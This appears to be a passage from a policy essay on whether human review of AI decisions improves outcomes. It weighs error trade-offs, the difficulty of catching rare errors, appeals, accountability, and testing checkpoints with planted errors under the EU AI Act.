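Over 10,000 cases, review adds 100 ordinary errors and prevents 5 catastrophes, so it is worthwhile if a catastrophe does more than 20 times as much harm as an ordinary error. An experiment that measured only accuracy would show a loss of about one percentage point. If the reviewer's time on each case counts as 1% of the harm of an ordinary error, 10,000 reviews are equivalent to another 100 errors, and the threshold doubles to 40 times.

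Choosing which cases to review can make a large difference. If the organisation can pick out 1,000 cases that contain 8 of the 10 potential catastrophes, and reviewers perform as before on those cases, they will add 10 ordinary errors and prevent 4 catastrophes. Leaving aside the reviewers' time, review is then worthwhile if a catastrophe does more than 2.5 times as much harm as an ordinary error.

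All of this assumes that reviewers catch half of the catastrophic errors, and there is little evidence that they do. The most encouraging result comes from the court files, where AI help raised correct rejections by 33 points for one class of serious error. In the experiment with teaching videos, experts noticed only 55% of the largest planted errors, though they noticed smaller ones even less often, and they often failed to act on what they noticed. If reviewers stopped 20% of the catastrophic errors instead of 50%, the break-even point in the table would rise from 20 to 50.

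None of these experiments involved errors as rare as one in a thousand, and rare errors are harder to spot. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for a target among other objects missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Someone who checks the output of a very accurate AI is in a similar position to the people looking for rare targets.

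Rare errors are also hard to study. A trial would need about 47,000 cases in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in rare errors from 0.1% to 0.05%, but only about 3,800 to have the same chance of detecting the rise in ordinary errors from 2% to 3%. A medium-sized trial is therefore likely to detect the harm that review does and miss the benefit. The referee's argument could be correct for many checkpoints even if no experiment in the literature is large enough to show it, but that doesn't justify assuming it is correct for all of them.

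### Reasons for review besides accuracy

A person refused a loan or a benefit may want someone to hear her side. The right to contest a decision under Article 22 gives her that chance, and it also brings in information the system may lack, such as that an address is wrong or that an illness explains a missed payment. Reviewing decisions on request is often a better way to provide that hearing than briefly checking every decision. Spending three minutes on each of 10,000 decisions takes 500 hours. If 5% of people contest their decisions, the same time allows an hour for each of them.

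But appeals reveal only the errors that someone notices and has a reason to report. A patient whose scan wrongly looks clear won't appeal, and neither will a dangerous defendant whom the court has released. Some people with good grounds to appeal won't know how. To catch these errors, an organisation needs checks that don't depend on the person affected.

Accountability is another common reason for a checkpoint, since a named person who approved a decision can explain it and answer for it. This is useful only if she had the time, information and authority to decide otherwise. If she had to approve 200 outputs an hour, holding her responsible protects the managers who set the quota and chose the system. Those managers can be accountable without approving individual cases, for example by signing off on the error rates they consider acceptable.

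A rule may also require a human checkpoint for the sake of legitimacy. Many people think that only a human being should decide to imprison someone, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Experiments on accuracy cannot refute that view, but they can show how much accuracy a court gives up by acting on it. A court that keeps its judges on principle may still want to know whether showing them a risk score makes their decisions better or worse. If it justifies its decisions by saying that a judge made them, it should also be sure that the judge did more than confirm the machine's output.

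These reasons depend on accuracy more than they seem to. A right to contest a decision is of little use if the reviewer can't tell a wrong decision from a right one, or tends to side with the machine anyway.

### Synergy as one sign of a reliable process

A patient has to decide whether to accept her diagnosis. Ferrario and colleagues point out that she can't use synergy to decide this directly, because researchers can calculate it only after they know the correct answers. They propose treating synergy as evidence about the process that produced the diagnosis. Their argument draws on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right.

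On this account, the process is any suitably qualified person doing a particular kind of task with a particular AI, following a fixed procedure for consulting it. If doctors using that procedure have repeatedly outperformed both doctors working alone and the AI alone, the patient has some reason to trust the result. She has more reason if the system has stayed stable through updates, if the tests measured what matters for patients like her, and if the hospital trains and supervises its staff properly. Without those other signs, outperforming both would be weak evidence. By the same reasoning, a team that only equals a very accurate AI may still deserve her trust.

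The proposal fits the whole-arrangement standard and explains why an average can mislead. Ferrario and colleagues warn that an overall gain can hide a loss for a subgroup. Suppose a team raises accuracy from 81% to 86% for nine-tenths of patients but lowers it from 71% to 66% for the rest. Overall accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, but patients in the smaller group have good reason to object.

They also recommend that researchers look for efficient complementarity, meaning gains that justify the effort required. A checkpoint that adds half a point of accuracy through constant, tiring vigilance may not last after the study ends. Regulators would still have to decide how much weight to give each sign of reliability, and a long list of signs could make it easier to approve a system that does badly on the most important one.

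### What a tested checkpoint would measure

A useful test would give comparable cases to the person alone, the AI alone, and the AI with review as staff will carry it out, under their usual workload and time pressure. It should also include an option that takes less staff time, such as reviewing only the cases the AI is unsure about. Otherwise, the organisation might adopt a checkpoint that improves on the AI alone but wastes most of its reviewers' time.

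For each arrangement, the testers would count how often reviewers overrule the AI, how many of its errors they fix, and how many of its correct answers they change to wrong ones. They would count ordinary and severe errors separately, record the time per case, and break down the results by the groups of people affected. Before the test, the organisation should say how many ordinary errors it would accept to prevent a severe one, because it may be tempted afterwards to pick a figure that makes the checkpoint look worthwhile.

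Planting errors can partly solve the problem that severe errors are rare. In airport security, for example, X-ray machines occasionally show screeners the image of a weapon that isn't in the bag. With 200 planted errors spread thinly over a year's work, an organisation could estimate the share its reviewers catch to within about 7 percentage points, at far lower cost than a trial with 47,000 cases in each arm. If reviewers miss half of the planted errors and past records show that the AI makes 10 severe errors per 10,000 cases, about 5 of those 10 will get through. For the estimate to be reliable, the planted errors should resemble the AI's real mistakes rather than obvious absurdities. Someone must also remove any planted errors that reviewers approve before those errors take effect.

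The test results would go out of date, because a new version of the AI may make fewer errors or different ones, and reviewers may become less attentive or lose the skill to do the task themselves. The organisation would therefore have to repeat the test after major updates and occasionally give reviewers cases without the AI's answer.

Article 14 does not explicitly require any of this. But the amended AI Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on applying the article, and these could describe such a test and when a deployer should run it.
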